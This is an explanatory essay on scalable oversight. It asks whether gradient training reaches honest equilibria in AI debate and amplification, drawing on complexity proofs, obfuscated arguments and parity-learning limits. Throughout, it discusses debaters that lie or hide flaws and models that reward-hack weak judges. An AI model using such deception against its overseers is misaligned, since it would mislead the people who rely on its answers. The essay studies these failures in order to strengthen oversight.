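# Can gradient training find the honest strategies that debate and amplification reward?

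## What debate and amplification reward, and why an optimum is not yet a trained policy

Debate and iterated amplification are methods for training AI systems on questions that people cannot answer, or even check, by themselves. Researchers at OpenAI proposed both in 2018. In debate, two models argue in front of a human judge, who picks a winner. In iterated amplification, a person answers hard questions with the help of copies of a model, and the model then learns to give the same answers unaided. Both are forms of scalable oversight, which aims to reward AI systems correctly when people cannot efficiently judge their work. There are arguments that honest behaviour earns the highest reward under each method, but whether ordinary training arrives at that behaviour is a separate and much less settled question.

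### Why the judge needs help

A machine-learning system can improve only if it has some signal of how well it is doing. The rules of Go supply one for Go, and a person can supply one for photographs by labelling them. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) addresses tasks "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy or choosing between two designs for a city's transit system. A person can guess which transit design is better, but the guess may be far off, and waiting for the real outcome delays new data by ten years.

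Rewarding whatever a judge approves of, the obvious substitute, can train a model to win approval without being correct. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that training on human feedback optimises AI-written research to appear correct to human judges, so the errors that remain are the ones reviewers are unlikely to catch. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used a weak language model to judge mathematics solutions. When they trained a model without an opposing debater, its reward kept rising while the accuracy of its answers fell. Raising the reward by exploiting errors in the judge instead of doing the task better is called reward hacking.

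### Two ways to extend a judge's reach

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced the basic debate game. Two debater models receive a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, after which a judge reads the transcript and names one winner. The reward is zero-sum, so whatever one debater gains, the other loses.

*AI Safety via Debate* gives the example of a question about where to go on vacation. One debater answers Alaska and the other Bali. The judge might prefer Bali because it is warmer, but the Alaska side points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and the Bali side replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge sees only the single line of argument that the debaters chose to contest, not a full list of considerations. A debater who switches to Hawaii halfway through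 loses. After training, developers can drop the debate and ask the model for its answer.

The honest strategy in this game is to give true answers and sound arguments to the best of the system's ability, including arguments that expose the other side's errors. Neither debater has to lie, because both may defend the same answer. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues treat as something to test in each setting.

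In amplification, as Christiano and colleagues describe it, a human H answers questions with help from a model X, with no opponent. H receives a question and thinks of a helpful subquestion, which a copy of X answers. After several such exchanges, H writes a final answer, and X is trained to predict that answer from the original question alone. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) expresses the scheme with one operator, Amp(M), which denotes a human answering with access to the model M, and M is repeatedly trained to imitate Amp(M).

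At first X answers at random, so H is effectively working alone, and X can learn only answers that H could have found unaided. H can then use X's answers to these easy questions to handle slightly harder ones, which X learns next. X's training target keeps changing, because H and the copies of X answer better together whenever X improves. To save human time, another model learns to imitate H's part of the work. The honest strategy is for each copy to give the true answer to each subquestion it receives, as well as it can. What counts as a good final answer depends entirely on how H splits questions and combines the replies, so if H combines them badly, X will learn the mistake.

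### How a verdict changes a network

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers called weights. Given the debate so far, it produces probabilities for what to write next. This mapping from situations to probabilities of actions is the network's policy. The usual way to improve it is gradient descent, which computes whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the error on a batch of examples, adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. Gradient descent uses only the slope of the error at the current weights, so a much better setting elsewhere has no influence unless a path of small improvements leads there.

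Amplification can use gradient descent directly because the model can imitate the text of H's answer. Debate provides only a verdict, so it relies on reinforcement learning. The model samples some statements, the verdict becomes a number, and the update makes the statements from better-than-average debates more probable. But the update never reinforces a statement the model doesn't sample, and the verdict covers the whole transcript without identifying the statement that lost the debate.

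In self-play, one model takes both sides of the debate. In a fairly typical version, from Kenton and colleagues, a judge with frozen weights votes eight times on each debate. If *r* is the fraction of votes favouring the solver, the model earns *r* when it plays the solver and 1 − *r* when it plays the critic. Training in both roles updates the same weights.

An equilibrium is a pair of policies where neither debater can gain by changing only its own policy. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) adds that the relevant policies govern play across all debates, not the moves of one round. The definition does not cover how two networks would reach an equilibrium.

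### A debate about a sum

Irving and colleagues illustrate their game with a debate about how many primes lie below a very large number. The same idea works for a debate about the sum of a list of eight digits: 3, 8, 5, 2, 7, 1, 9, 4. The correct answer is 39. Suppose the judge can only add two numbers and look up one entry in the list.

One debater, the proposer, announces a total for the list and for each half. The other, the responder, points at the half it disputes. The proposer splits that half again, and they continue until they reach a single entry, which the judge looks up. Suppose the list has eight entries and its halves sum to 18 and 21, but the proposer announces a total of 41. It must then misstate at least one half, and it claims 18 and 23. The responder disputes the 23, which the proposer splits into 8 and 15. The responder disputes the 15, which the proposer splits into 9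 and 6. The responder disputes the 6, the judge looks up that entry and finds a 4, and the proposer loses. Three challenges settle the dispute for a list of eight, and twenty would be enough for a list of a million.

### Five questions in place of one

"Honesty is the winning strategy" can mean several things, and a safety argument built on debate needs most of them. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, complain that earlier work mostly analysed the game for a known judge and ignored the fact that debate is a training protocol. That a winning strategy exists, they write, "does not imply that the winning strategy can be found". It helps to pull the claim apart further than that:

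- Existence: does the game have an optimum in which play is honest?
- Representation: does some setting of this network's weights play that way?
- Cost: can the network play that way with a feasible amount of computation?
- Learnability: does the training method reach such weights with a feasible number of examples and steps?
- Selection: if training could also settle somewhere else, does it settle on honest play?

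It is easy to show that the sum game has an honest optimum. If the total is false, at least one of the halves must be false too, so a responder that can add will trace the error to a single entry. A proposer that reports only true figures cannot lose. Together, these facts imply that the proposer tells the truth in every equilibrium. Irving and colleagues prove a similar but much more general result, which covers every problem in the large complexity class PSPACE, but their proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

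Representation is just as easy for the eight digits, since a sum is about the simplest thing a network can compute, and this one takes only seven additions. For the primes, an honest strategy exists but takes too much computation to carry out. Counting all the primes of up to 200 bits takes something like 2<sup>100</sup> steps, or about 10<sup>30</sup>, by the best method that Irving and colleagues cite. The judge would still need only some two hundred rounds of addition and one primality test at the end, but the honest proposer could not feasibly compute its opening statement. Later protocols try to address this problem, and *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes games in which the side arguing for the correct answer has the larger expected payoff even under a limit on its running time.

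Learnability can fail when all of that is in order. Suppose the responder has not yet learned anything and points at random. A proposer that tucks its whole error into one entry gets caught in one debate out of eight. Its announced total is wrong every single time, and it collects seven eighths of the full reward. On a list of a million the honest policy and this one differ in reward by about one part in a million, and the noise of sampling would bury the difference. The pressure towards honesty has to come from a competent responder, which must itself learn from verdicts, and against this proposer a random responder on the long list wins about once in a million debates. (A proposer that errs all over the list is much easier to catch, so early training may go well and then stall.)

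Selection is the subtlest of the five. Suppose the responder has drifted into mostly pointing left, choosing the right-hand half with probability *p* at each of its three turns, while the proposer keeps its error in the last entry. The responder then wins with probability *p*³. At *p* = 0.01 that is one debate in a million, and doubling *p* raises it only to eight in a million. This is not an equilibrium, because a responder that always pointed right would win every time. But gradient descent moves in small steps, and small changes in *p* barely increase the reward here. The reward curve therefore looks flat, as it would if training had converged on honest play.

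Buhl and colleagues' argument for the safety of a debate-trained system has the same gap. They would take diminishing returns from training as evidence that it has reached a local equilibrium, one that small changes don't improve on. They also need to show that this equilibrium is close to a global one, and they say they have no good evidence that gradient descent won't get stuck in a local minimum.

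### What the 2018 paper conceded

Irving and colleagues hoped that debate's equilibria would be truthful and, separately, that gradient descent could find them and stay near them. Their only machine-learning experiment tested the first hope. Two players, one assigned to be honest and the other to lie, took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to a judge, an image classifier that saw nothing else. With six pixels revealed, the judge was 88.9% accurate, compared with 59.4% when the pixels were chosen at random. A tree search with full access to the judge picked every move, rather than a trained network, so the result is decent evidence about near-optimal play but no evidence about learning.

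In "AI safety via debate," Irving, Christiano and Amodei wrote that they knew of no theory of why self-play should stably converge to optimal play. They specifically feared a cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest and to point out flaws, then forget how to expose lies because there are none left to expose. One debater then goes back to lying and wins for a while.

The sum game shows why the reward does not prevent the forgetting. Against a truthful proposer, the responder loses every debate however well it plays, so it gets no gradient to maintain its skill. An honest proposer and a careless responder even form an equilibrium, since neither can gain by changing alone. This equilibrium is fragile because the proposer can start making errors on entries the responder never disputes without losing reward.

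As a remedy, Irving and colleagues mention training against a pool of opponents saved from earlier stages, so that old lies keep appearing. They say this is neither guaranteed to work nor always necessary; the first version of the Go program AlphaGo used such a pool, and later versions did not. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) notes that sampling evenly from all past policies can waste much of the training on opponents too weak to learn from.

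Go was the main reason for optimism in 2018, but it now also gives reason for doubt. Self-play produced superhuman players. Yet *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports opponents that exploit KataGo, a program that beats human professionals, even though these opponents lose to most amateurs. An equilibrium player could not be exploited this way. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested three defences, and newly trained adversaries overcame all of them. Go's rules determine the winner without error, so judging mistakes cannot explain these failures. For debate, the worry would be a model that defeats every lie it met in training but falls for a simple new one.

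Theory has advanced since 2018 but does not yet cover language models. In *The Hidden Game Problem*, Buzaglo, Golowich and Hazan (2025) restate the classical result that if both players in a zero-sum game use methods that do about as well, in hindsight, as the best fixed strategy, their play averaged over time converges to an equilibrium. However, developers normally deploy the latest network, not an average over its history. *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (2026) restates earlier findings that the current strategies may diverge or cycle under several standard methods, and that modified gradient methods prevent this in simple games.

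A game between neural networks may have no equilibrium, as *Solving Neural Min-Max Games* (Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2025) points out. The paper proves that a form of gradient training in which the players update in turn gets arbitrarily close to an equilibrium under certain conditions. Nobody trains debaters under those conditions, which are two-layer networks, a special class of games with a well-behaved underlying structure, and a network width that grows with the cube of the number of training examples.

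Irving and colleagues raised two further doubts. The first is that real systems will reach only approximately optimal play, and the hope that such play is also honest is, in their words, "far from a solid argument". The second is that the training process could be unsafe even if it ends at an aligned equilibrium. Convergence also remains an open problem. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), includes the question of whether anyone can derive a learning rate (the size of each gradient step) that guarantees convergence to an equilibrium where honesty is optimal. The agenda lists this question among those with no known prior work.

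## Proofs about how much computation an honest strategy needs

However well gradient descent works, it cannot produce an honest strategy that needs more computation than the network can do. A language model does a roughly fixed amount of arithmetic for each word it writes, so the length of its output limits the total. Most of the theory of debate concerns this limit. The 2018 proof put no bound on the debaters' computation. Later protocols have brought the computation the honest side needs closer to what a real network could do, but each result depends on some condition.

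### Optimal play with unlimited debaters

Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with an arbitrary polynomial-time program, one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. They worked out which questions optimal debaters could settle with such a judge. The judge alone can handle P, the class of questions that can be answered in polynomial time. If one model offers a solution for the judge to check, the pair can handle NP, the class of questions whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time. If an opponent may reply once, the judged statement becomes "there is a move *x* such that, for every reply *y*, the judge accepts". Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the question's length, debate reaches PSPACE, which contains everything a computer can solve with a polynomial amount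 of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes perfect play in Go with a turn limit and the simulation of a physical process for an exponential number of steps.

The proof takes two lines, because complexity theorists already knew how to rewrite any PSPACE problem as a chain of this kind. But to choose a good first move, a debater has to know whether any reply defeats it, which depends on whether any answer defeats that reply, and so on. With only two options per turn, a debate of 100 turns can go about 10<sup>30</sup> ways, and nobody knows a general shortcut. So Irving and colleagues assumed their models had "arbitrary computational power". They called the results "analogies only" and did not expect practical systems to reach all of PSPACE.

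They also described a case in which the honest strategy is probably unlearnable. Suppose the question is about the outcome of a random simulation. Fixing the random numbers in advance keeps the problem in PSPACE, but the honest debater must then predict what a possibly chaotic system does under those exact numbers.

The proof also relies on unlimited computing power to let the honest debater find any flaw in the other side's argument. When both debaters have the same modest computing power, the one hiding a flaw may have the advantage.

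### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Something similar happened in the debates about physics problems that Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020), which used human debaters and judges. A dishonest debater could often make an argument that both debaters knew was wrong, but neither could find the error. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem and had no fix for it.

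Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A fast test shows that the number is not prime but does not reveal its factors. Suppose a liar claims that it is prime because no number from 2 up to its square root (about 2<sup>1024</sup>) divides it. The liar splits this range in half and claims that neither half contains a factor. The honest responder has to say which of the two claims is false, but knows only that one of them is. The liar then splits the chosen half in the same way, and after 1,024 rounds one number is left, which the judge can check with a single division.

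This is the same game as the debate about the sum of a list, except that there a responder can add up half the list to check the stated figure. Here, choosing the correct half 1,024 times in a row would amount to factoring the number, which nobody knows how to do in a feasible time. A responder that guesses will succeed on average once in 2<sup>1024</sup> debates, because after one wrong choice the liar is defending a true claim.

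The honest side's argument looks no better to the judge. It consists of the fast test's result and a long proof that the test is reliable. The liar can reply that some step of the proof must be wrong, though it can't say which. Every step of the honest argument holds up when the judge checks it, but so does almost every step of the dishonest one.

Barnes and Christiano doubt that this trick would work in a real debate, since the honest debater could explain that factoring is much harder than checking a proof. The physics cases worried them more. In their recipe for defending an answer that may be false, the debater picks a related subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong, argues that the subclaim implies the answer, and then defends the subclaim the same way. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something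 true or has collected many false assumptions that make the answer easy to defend. Honest arguments on such problems were also long and fragile. Two of them had about 30 claims each with less than half of the tree filled in, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim at the bottom to side with the honest debater.

Debate is much weaker in theory if debaters can compute only what is feasible in polynomial time. Barnes and Christiano argue that a judge can then trust only conclusions in the class MA, where one party writes out a full proof and a checker with access to random numbers reads it. They thought this limit also applied to amplification, which relies on the same kind of tree of subquestions.

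### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* avoids hidden flaws by dropping the recursion. The task is a set of instructions that takes *T* steps to carry out, and some of the steps call for a human judgement. The paper models human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers any question put to it in one step. Debaters predict what people would say, and only the judge's queries use up real people's time. In the basic protocol:

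1. The proposer writes out every step of the work.
2. The responder names one step that it says is wrong.
3. The judge checks that step, with at most one question to a human.

An honest responder finds a false step by doing the work itself and comparing the results. For a task that takes *T* steps, this takes at most about *T* log *T* steps, which is not much more than doing the task. The number of human judgements stays constant however long the task is. The guarantee holds even against a liar with unlimited computing power, since the liar has no way to hide the false step.

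People disagree, so the paper also covers random judgements. Its example is a literature review on whether caffeine helps students learn. The proposer might state that three quarters of people would find a clear flaw in some study. The responder can stop the debate there, and the judge then polls people to check whether the fraction is close to three quarters. Small errors in such fractions may add up over a long task, so the theorem requires that the final answer's probability shift by less than *K* times the largest error in any one fraction. The honest debater's computation then grows to about *K*²*T* log *T* steps, the judge needs about *K*² human judgements, and the correct side wins with probability at least 3/5. An average over many people's answers easily meets the condition, but whether an odd or even number of them said yes is far from meeting it, because one changed answer flips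 the result.

The theorem for open-ended tasks bounds the running time of an honest debater who is already given a witness, meaning a correct solution together with whatever justification the checking needs. Defending a good plan then takes little computation, but the bound excludes the computation needed to find the plan, which matters for training.

The other problem is that somebody has to write out the argument in steps that a human could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a companion post to the paper, points out that this version could be as long as a language model's training data, while the model relies on learned shortcuts that take far fewer steps. Suppose a model needs 1,000 steps and each would take another 1,000 to justify to a person. The full transcript would have a million steps. A two-level debate, in which the proposer expands only the disputed step, needs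 2,000. But this brings back the obfuscation problem, because a liar can hide one false claim among the first 1,000 steps that neither side can tell from the true ones.

The post explores a possible solution in which the responder tests the proposer on a problem whose answer the responder already knows. In the factoring case, the responder secretly multiplies two primes and asks a fresh copy of the proposer about the factors of the product. If the copy claims to know and gets it wrong, the responder has shown that the proposer's claims about intervals are a bluff. This doesn't work for some other problems, such as ones built from cryptographic hash functions, because it is too hard to produce a convincing instance along with its solution.

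Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, give protocols in which a single prover, without an opponent, convinces an efficient judge of the result of a computation that consults an oracle. Developers would then not need to train a competent responder. However, either the result must not change if a small fraction of the oracle's answers are corrupted, or the oracle must have a simple algebraic structure, which nobody expects human judgement to have.

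### Betting on subclaims

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, brought the recursion back. Their responder, the estimator, no longer has to find the flaw. It only has to put sensible probabilities on the subclaims. The prover is the side that answers the question, and a debate goes as follows:

1. The prover answers yes or no, and the estimator states a probability that the true answer is yes. A random draw with that probability earns the prover a small reward if it matches the prover's answer.
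2. The prover declares the estimator's probability too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into *q* subclaims.
3. The estimator gives the subclaims probabilities one at a time. After each, a trusted random draw settles whether the subclaim counts as true, and the estimator sees the result before it continues.
4. A fixed rule combines the draws into a verdict on the original claim. If the verdict departs from the estimator's earlier probability in the direction that the prover declared, the prover gains by the size of the difference. If it departs the other way, the prover loses by as much. The estimator's reward is always the opposite.
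5. The prover picks one subclaim, and the two return to step 2 with that subclaim and its probability. In the last round a human judgement takes the place of the draws.

Here the prover has to find a mistake in the estimator's probabilities, whereas in older recursive debates the responder had to find the mistake in the argument. Suppose the prover lists 100 intervals, exactly one of which contains a factor, and neither side knows which. The estimator assigns 99% probability to each claim that an interval contains no factor. If the prover picks one claim and bets that 99% is too low, it gains 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the other, so on average it gains nothing.

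A dishonest estimator might instead give a low probability to something true. It must then either keep giving estimates that are too low at every level until a human contradicts it, or return to the truth at some point and contradict itself. In both cases, an honest prover earns a reward. The stakes grow from round to round so that this one reward outweighs all the earlier losses. With the proof's typical settings, they grow at least fortyfold each round.

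The estimator can still avoid a large penalty for a wrong verdict if the argument is sensitive to small errors. Suppose a true claim depends on 100 subclaims that must all be true. If the estimator gives each subclaim a 99% probability and treats them as independent, the whole claim gets a probability of only 37%. Yet each subclaim's probability is off by only one percentage point, so the honest prover can earn almost no reward. The theorem therefore requires the argument to be stable, meaning that changing all the subclaims' probabilities by less than ε changes the probability of the combined verdict by less than ρε, where ρ is below 1. A majority vote over many well-supported subclaims can meet this requirement, but an argument that needs every one of many subclaims to be true does not.

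Only the honest prover's success depends on stability. A dishonest prover can't profit from an unstable argument, because the estimator can simply doubt it. This makes the protocol safe against obfuscation, but I would be wrong to call the 2020 problem solved, 

because the honest physics arguments in those debates were long and fragile too. An estimator would doubt them just as much as the lies.

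Brown-Cohen and colleagues show how to make an argument stable by replacing every human judgement in it with a majority vote over several independent pieces of evidence. The protocol cannot check that the evidence is independent. If all the pieces share an error, the vote will produce the same error, making the protocol less safe as well as less useful.

### A small estimator that nobody can construct

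The proof shows that for every prover strategy, there is an estimator that keeps the prover's payoff within η of the intended value. This estimator is a circuit with on the order of *q* · 2<sup>2*q*</sup> · *n* · *d*²/η² gates, where *n* is the length of the question and *d* is the number of rounds, and each gate may query the prover's strategy. For a fixed *q*, the circuit's size is polynomial in *n*, so the estimator needs only moderately more computation than the prover.

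The fixed factor is enormous, though. The result about equilibria needs η to be around ε/*n*, which makes the circuit grow roughly as *n*³, so it takes less computation than writing out the full argument only if that argument has more than *n*³ steps. For an argument of *n*⁴ steps and ε = 0.1, the theorem guarantees correct answers to more than 60% of questions. Leaving constants aside, the proof's formula for *q* then gives over a hundred million subclaims per round, and 2<sup>2*q*</sup> has tens of millions of digits. This is an upper bound from one proof, and a practical estimator might need far less.

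The more serious difficulty is that constructing the circuit requires the true answers, which take exponential time to compute. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say their algorithm "cannot be run". It starts with an estimator that treats all combinations of answers as equally likely. It then searches for any test, built from the prover's strategy, that can distinguish the estimator's probabilities from the true answers, and shifts the probabilities so that the test no longer can. Each shift requires the true answers. A theorem about online gradient descent guarantees that this process ends after relatively few shifts, and each shift adds only a small piece to the circuit. This gradient descent is part of the proof and does not involve training a network on verdicts.

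The UK AI Security Institute calls the exponential time "likely necessary" in its complexity-theory agenda for The Alignment Project, an international research fund. It invites researchers to prove this or find a counterexample, and to look for natural assumptions under which a polynomial-time version exists. Even if the exponential time is proved necessary, training could still succeed, because a trained estimator learns from the human judgements at the bottom of its debates and may face provers that are much easier to handle than the worst case. The first attempt to fine-tune language models under this protocol has begun to test whether the provers are easier in practice.

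The guarantee is also for a Stackelberg equilibrium, which is weaker than the kind of equilibrium usual in debate. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player commits to a strategy and the other then chooses its best response. Here the prover commits first, because the proof builds a different estimator for each prover. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to update the estimator several times for each update of the prover, so that the prover always learns against an estimator close to the best response.

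### Checking whether an argument is too sensitive

In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) gave a protocol that covers the same class of stable problems without needing an estimator. The proposer splits its claim into *q* subclaims and labels each one true or false. The labels must imply the claim under a combining rule agreed on beforehand. The responder then computes how sensitive the verdict is to wrong labels, and if the result exceeds a limit ρ (a different quantity from the ρ in the stability condition), the proposer loses immediately. Otherwise the responder picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities from the same calculation, and the debate continues on that subclaim until it reaches a single claim that a human checks.

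Suppose a claim counts as true if most of 99 published papers support it, and the proposer labels 66 of them as supporting it. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers really support it, so at least 17 of the 66 labels are wrong. A responder that picks one of the 66 at random, without knowing anything about the papers, has a better than one in four chance of finding a wrong label. If the proposer labels only 50 papers as supporting the claim, a single wrong label could change the outcome, and the chance of finding it can fall to one in fifty.

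Fractional block sensitivity, a measure from the theory of query complexity, extends this to any combining rule. The responder gives each subclaim a weight so that every set of wrong labels that could flip the verdict has a total weight of at least 1, and it keeps the sum of all the weights as small as possible. That sum is the sensitivity, ρ. With 66 supporting papers, each gets a weight of 1/17, for a total of about 3.9. If the responder picks subclaims in proportion to their weights, it picks a falsely labeled one with probability at least 1/ρ at each level. Over *d* levels, it catches a lie with probability at least ρ<sup>−*d*</sup>. For ρ = 4 and five levels, that is one debate in 1,024. The full tree would have 99⁵ claims at the bottom, or about 9.5 billion.

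Li and colleagues prove that honest play is a dominant strategy for both sides, meaning that it is best whatever the opponent does. This holds for every question, whereas the guarantee for prover-estimator debate is an average over many questions. For the responder, the result relies on repeating the debate about ρ<sup>*d*</sup> log *n* times per question, because in a single debate a responder that happened to know where the lie was could do better than honest play by going straight to it.

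The responder's strategy is feasible to run in the cases that Li and colleagues have in mind. The responder never has to judge whether a subclaim is true, and its calculation is a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem. The program has a constraint for every set of labels that could flip the verdict, up to 2<sup>*q*</sup> in total, so it could be slow to solve if the combining rule is complicated and there are many subclaims. For a majority vote, the answer is immediate.

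The honest proposer's running time is also modest, but only if the proposer can find a suitable tree of subclaims and answer every one correctly. With five levels and 99 subclaims at each level, it would answer about 500 in one debate. The theorem doesn't help a model that gets the answer right through a learned shortcut but can't break it down into subclaims that it also gets right.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better on the same tree as long as human judgement is a black box. They call this instance-optimality. If every step has a sensitivity of at least ρ, any checker needs on the order of ρ<sup>*d*</sup> judgements to tell a true claim from a false one reliably, even with an honest responder's help and the whole tree in view. For the five-level example, being right 95% of the time takes at least 922 judgements. The count includes the responder's predictions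 of human judgement, so it doesn't contradict doubly-efficient debate, where the judge asks one question but the responder works through the entire argument. Li and colleagues leave open whether a protocol could do better by using the responder's ability to solve problems.

### What the proofs assume about training

The theorems establish which strategies exist and how much computation they need. In prover-estimator debate, for instance, the honest side's guarantee assumes that some member of a set of possible debaters answers every subclaim correctly. The set might contain every setting of one network's weights, and the proof doesn't depend on which of them training would reach. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* links its theory to practice with the condition "if training succeeds". Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend standard methods that converge to Stackelberg equilibria,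 but they don't identify one that does so for neural networks. Li and colleagues state that dominant strategies are much easier to train for in practice, which is plausible, but they offer no experiment.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues do consider the strength of the training signal. In naive recursive debate with a responder that picks at random, exposing one lie would take about *n*<sup>*c*</sup> debates, where *n* is the length of the question and *n*<sup>*c*</sup> is the length of the full argument. Their protocol reduces this to about *n*. For a question of length 1,000 and *c* = 4, that is a thousand debates instead of a trillion. But the improvement requires an estimator that already responds well to the prover. In Li and colleagues' protocol, the responder doesn't need to learn its part, but a liar in the five-level example may still win 1,023 debates out of 1,024. Developers can either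 repeat each debate thousands of times before giving a reward or train on a very small difference in reward between honesty and lying.

Training also reinforces only answers that the model samples, so Buhl and colleagues list exploration guarantees as a requirement separate from a solution to obfuscated arguments.

Training can fail to find a strategy even when the strategy takes very little computation to run. To beat the interval argument about RSA-2048 every time, a responder needs only the smaller of the two factors, which any modern network could store in 128 bytes, and one comparison per round. But a responder without the factor loses practically every debate, whichever halves it points at, so gradient descent gets no direction from the verdicts.

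## Proofs that gradient training fails on functions a network can represent

The responder facing the RSA-2048 argument lacked a fact that nobody knows. But gradient descent can also fail when the training data fully determine the right strategy and a textbook method would quickly find it. The standard example is parity, and many proofs about the limits of gradient training concern parity directly or rely on it.

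### An easy function

The parity of a chosen set of bits in an *n*-bit string is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. Theorists call a parity *k*-sparse when it depends on only *k* of the *n* bits. The learner receives random strings with their parities and must predict the parity of new strings without being told which positions count.

A small network can compute any parity. The usual hidden unit, a ReLU, outputs a weighted sum of its inputs when that sum is positive and zero otherwise. If the *k* chosen bits have a weight of 1 and the rest have a weight of 0, the sum is the number of ones among the chosen bits. The network's output then has to zigzag as this count goes from 0 to *k*, and each hidden unit adds one bend. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (Shoshani and Shamir, 2025) gives the number of units as *k* + 1, so a parity of ten bits needs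 eleven.

Learning the subset from examples is easy too. Suppose there are three bits, and the learner sees that 110 has parity 1, 011 has parity 1 and 111 has parity 0. The first and third strings differ only in the last bit but have different parities, so position 3 is in the subset. Position 2 is not, because otherwise 011 would have parity 0. Position 1 must then be in the subset, because 110 has parity 1. This is Gaussian elimination, the school method for solving linear equations, in an arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. For 50 bits, it takes slightly more than 50 examples and about 125,000 elementary operations.

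A small network could therefore represent an honest strategy that amounts to computing a parity, and run it with almost no compute, but gradient training might not find it.

### What the gradient contains

Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, measured how much the gradient changes when the target function changes. If the gradient is nearly the same for every possible target function, following it cannot reveal which one is correct.

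Let *p*(*x*) be the network's output on input *x*, and let *h*(*x*) be the correct answer, written as +1 or −1. With the squared error ½(*p* − *h*)², the gradient of the average error is

E[*p* · *g*] − E[*h* · *g*]

where *g*(*x*) lists the derivative of the output with respect to each weight, and E is the average over random inputs. The first term doesn't contain *h*. All the information about the target is in the second term, which is the correlation between the target and *g*.

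Two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs. Some position counts for one and not for the other, and flipping that bit changes one answer and leaves the other alone. Their correlation is therefore zero, which mathematicians express by calling them orthogonal, like axes at right angles. An arrow cannot point strongly along many such axes at once, because the squares of its shadows on all of them add up to no more than its own squared length. In the same way, for each weight, the squared correlations between its entry in *g* and all the candidate targets add up to at most the average square of that entry. Dividing by the number of candidates, |*H*|, and adding up over all the weights gives the bound:

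variance of the gradient across targets ≤ *G*² / |*H*|

Here *G*² is an upper limit on the average squared length of *g*. The bound holds for a network of any depth, width or design. A bigger network can have a larger *G*, but *G*² would have to grow as fast as the number of candidate subsets to compensate.

The table below gives the bound for strings of 50 bits. The last column is the typical size of the part of the gradient that depends on the target.

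| Bits that count | Candidate subsets | Signal, as a share of *G* |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 19,600 | at most 1/140 |
| 10 | about 10 billion | at most 1/101,000 |
| any number | about 10<sup>15</sup> | at most 1/34,000,000 |

Training estimates the gradient from a batch of *b* examples, and the estimate varies by chance from batch to batch by about *G*/√*b*. In a single step, the signal can match this noise only when the batch has about as many examples as there are candidates. A batch that large is practical for three bits, and Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, got ordinary networks to learn parities of two to four bits. Ten bits would take ten billion examples for one step. With no limit on the number of bits, the signal is about as small as the rounding error of 32-bit arithmetic. In the experiments of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, training on random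 subsets stopped beating chance at around 30 bits.

Barak and colleagues point out that a learner with nine of the ten positions right still predicts no better than a coin toss, so its accuracy doesn't show that it is close to the answer.

The variance bound alone does not prove that training fails, because it applies only to weights chosen without knowledge of the target. After one training step, the weights depend very slightly on the target, and such slight dependencies could build up. *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018) makes this objection and adds that the right algorithm can reconstruct the parity from the gradients on a list of random inputs. The formal result that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues rely on assumes that each gradient has an arbitrary error, though one much smaller than machine precision.

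### Learning from averages

Assumptions of that kind go back to *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning from Statistical Queries* (Kearns, 1998). In the statistical query (SQ) model, the learner asks about properties of labeled examples instead of seeing individual examples. It names a property, such as "bits 2 and 5 differ and the label is 1", and a tolerance τ. An oracle then returns the probability of that property, with an error of up to τ. Kearns wanted learning methods that could tolerate some wrong labels, and methods based on averages can. Practically every class of functions that people knew how to learn efficiently was also learnable in this way. The notable exception was parity, which Kearns proved is not learnable from statistical queries.

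A gradient is an average over examples, so a step of gradient descent on a large batch is roughly one statistical query per weight. This makes limits on statistical query learners relevant to neural networks.

*Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (Reyzin, 2020) gives a short version of the proof, which works by elimination. The useful part of any query measures how strongly the target correlates with a function the learner picked. By the argument about shadows, at most 1/τ² candidate parities can correlate with that function at τ or more. If the oracle returns zero, its answer is within tolerance for all the other candidates, so the query rules out at most 1/τ² candidates. With τ = 0.01, that is 10,000 per query, so ruling out the ten billion ten-bit subsets takes about a million queries.

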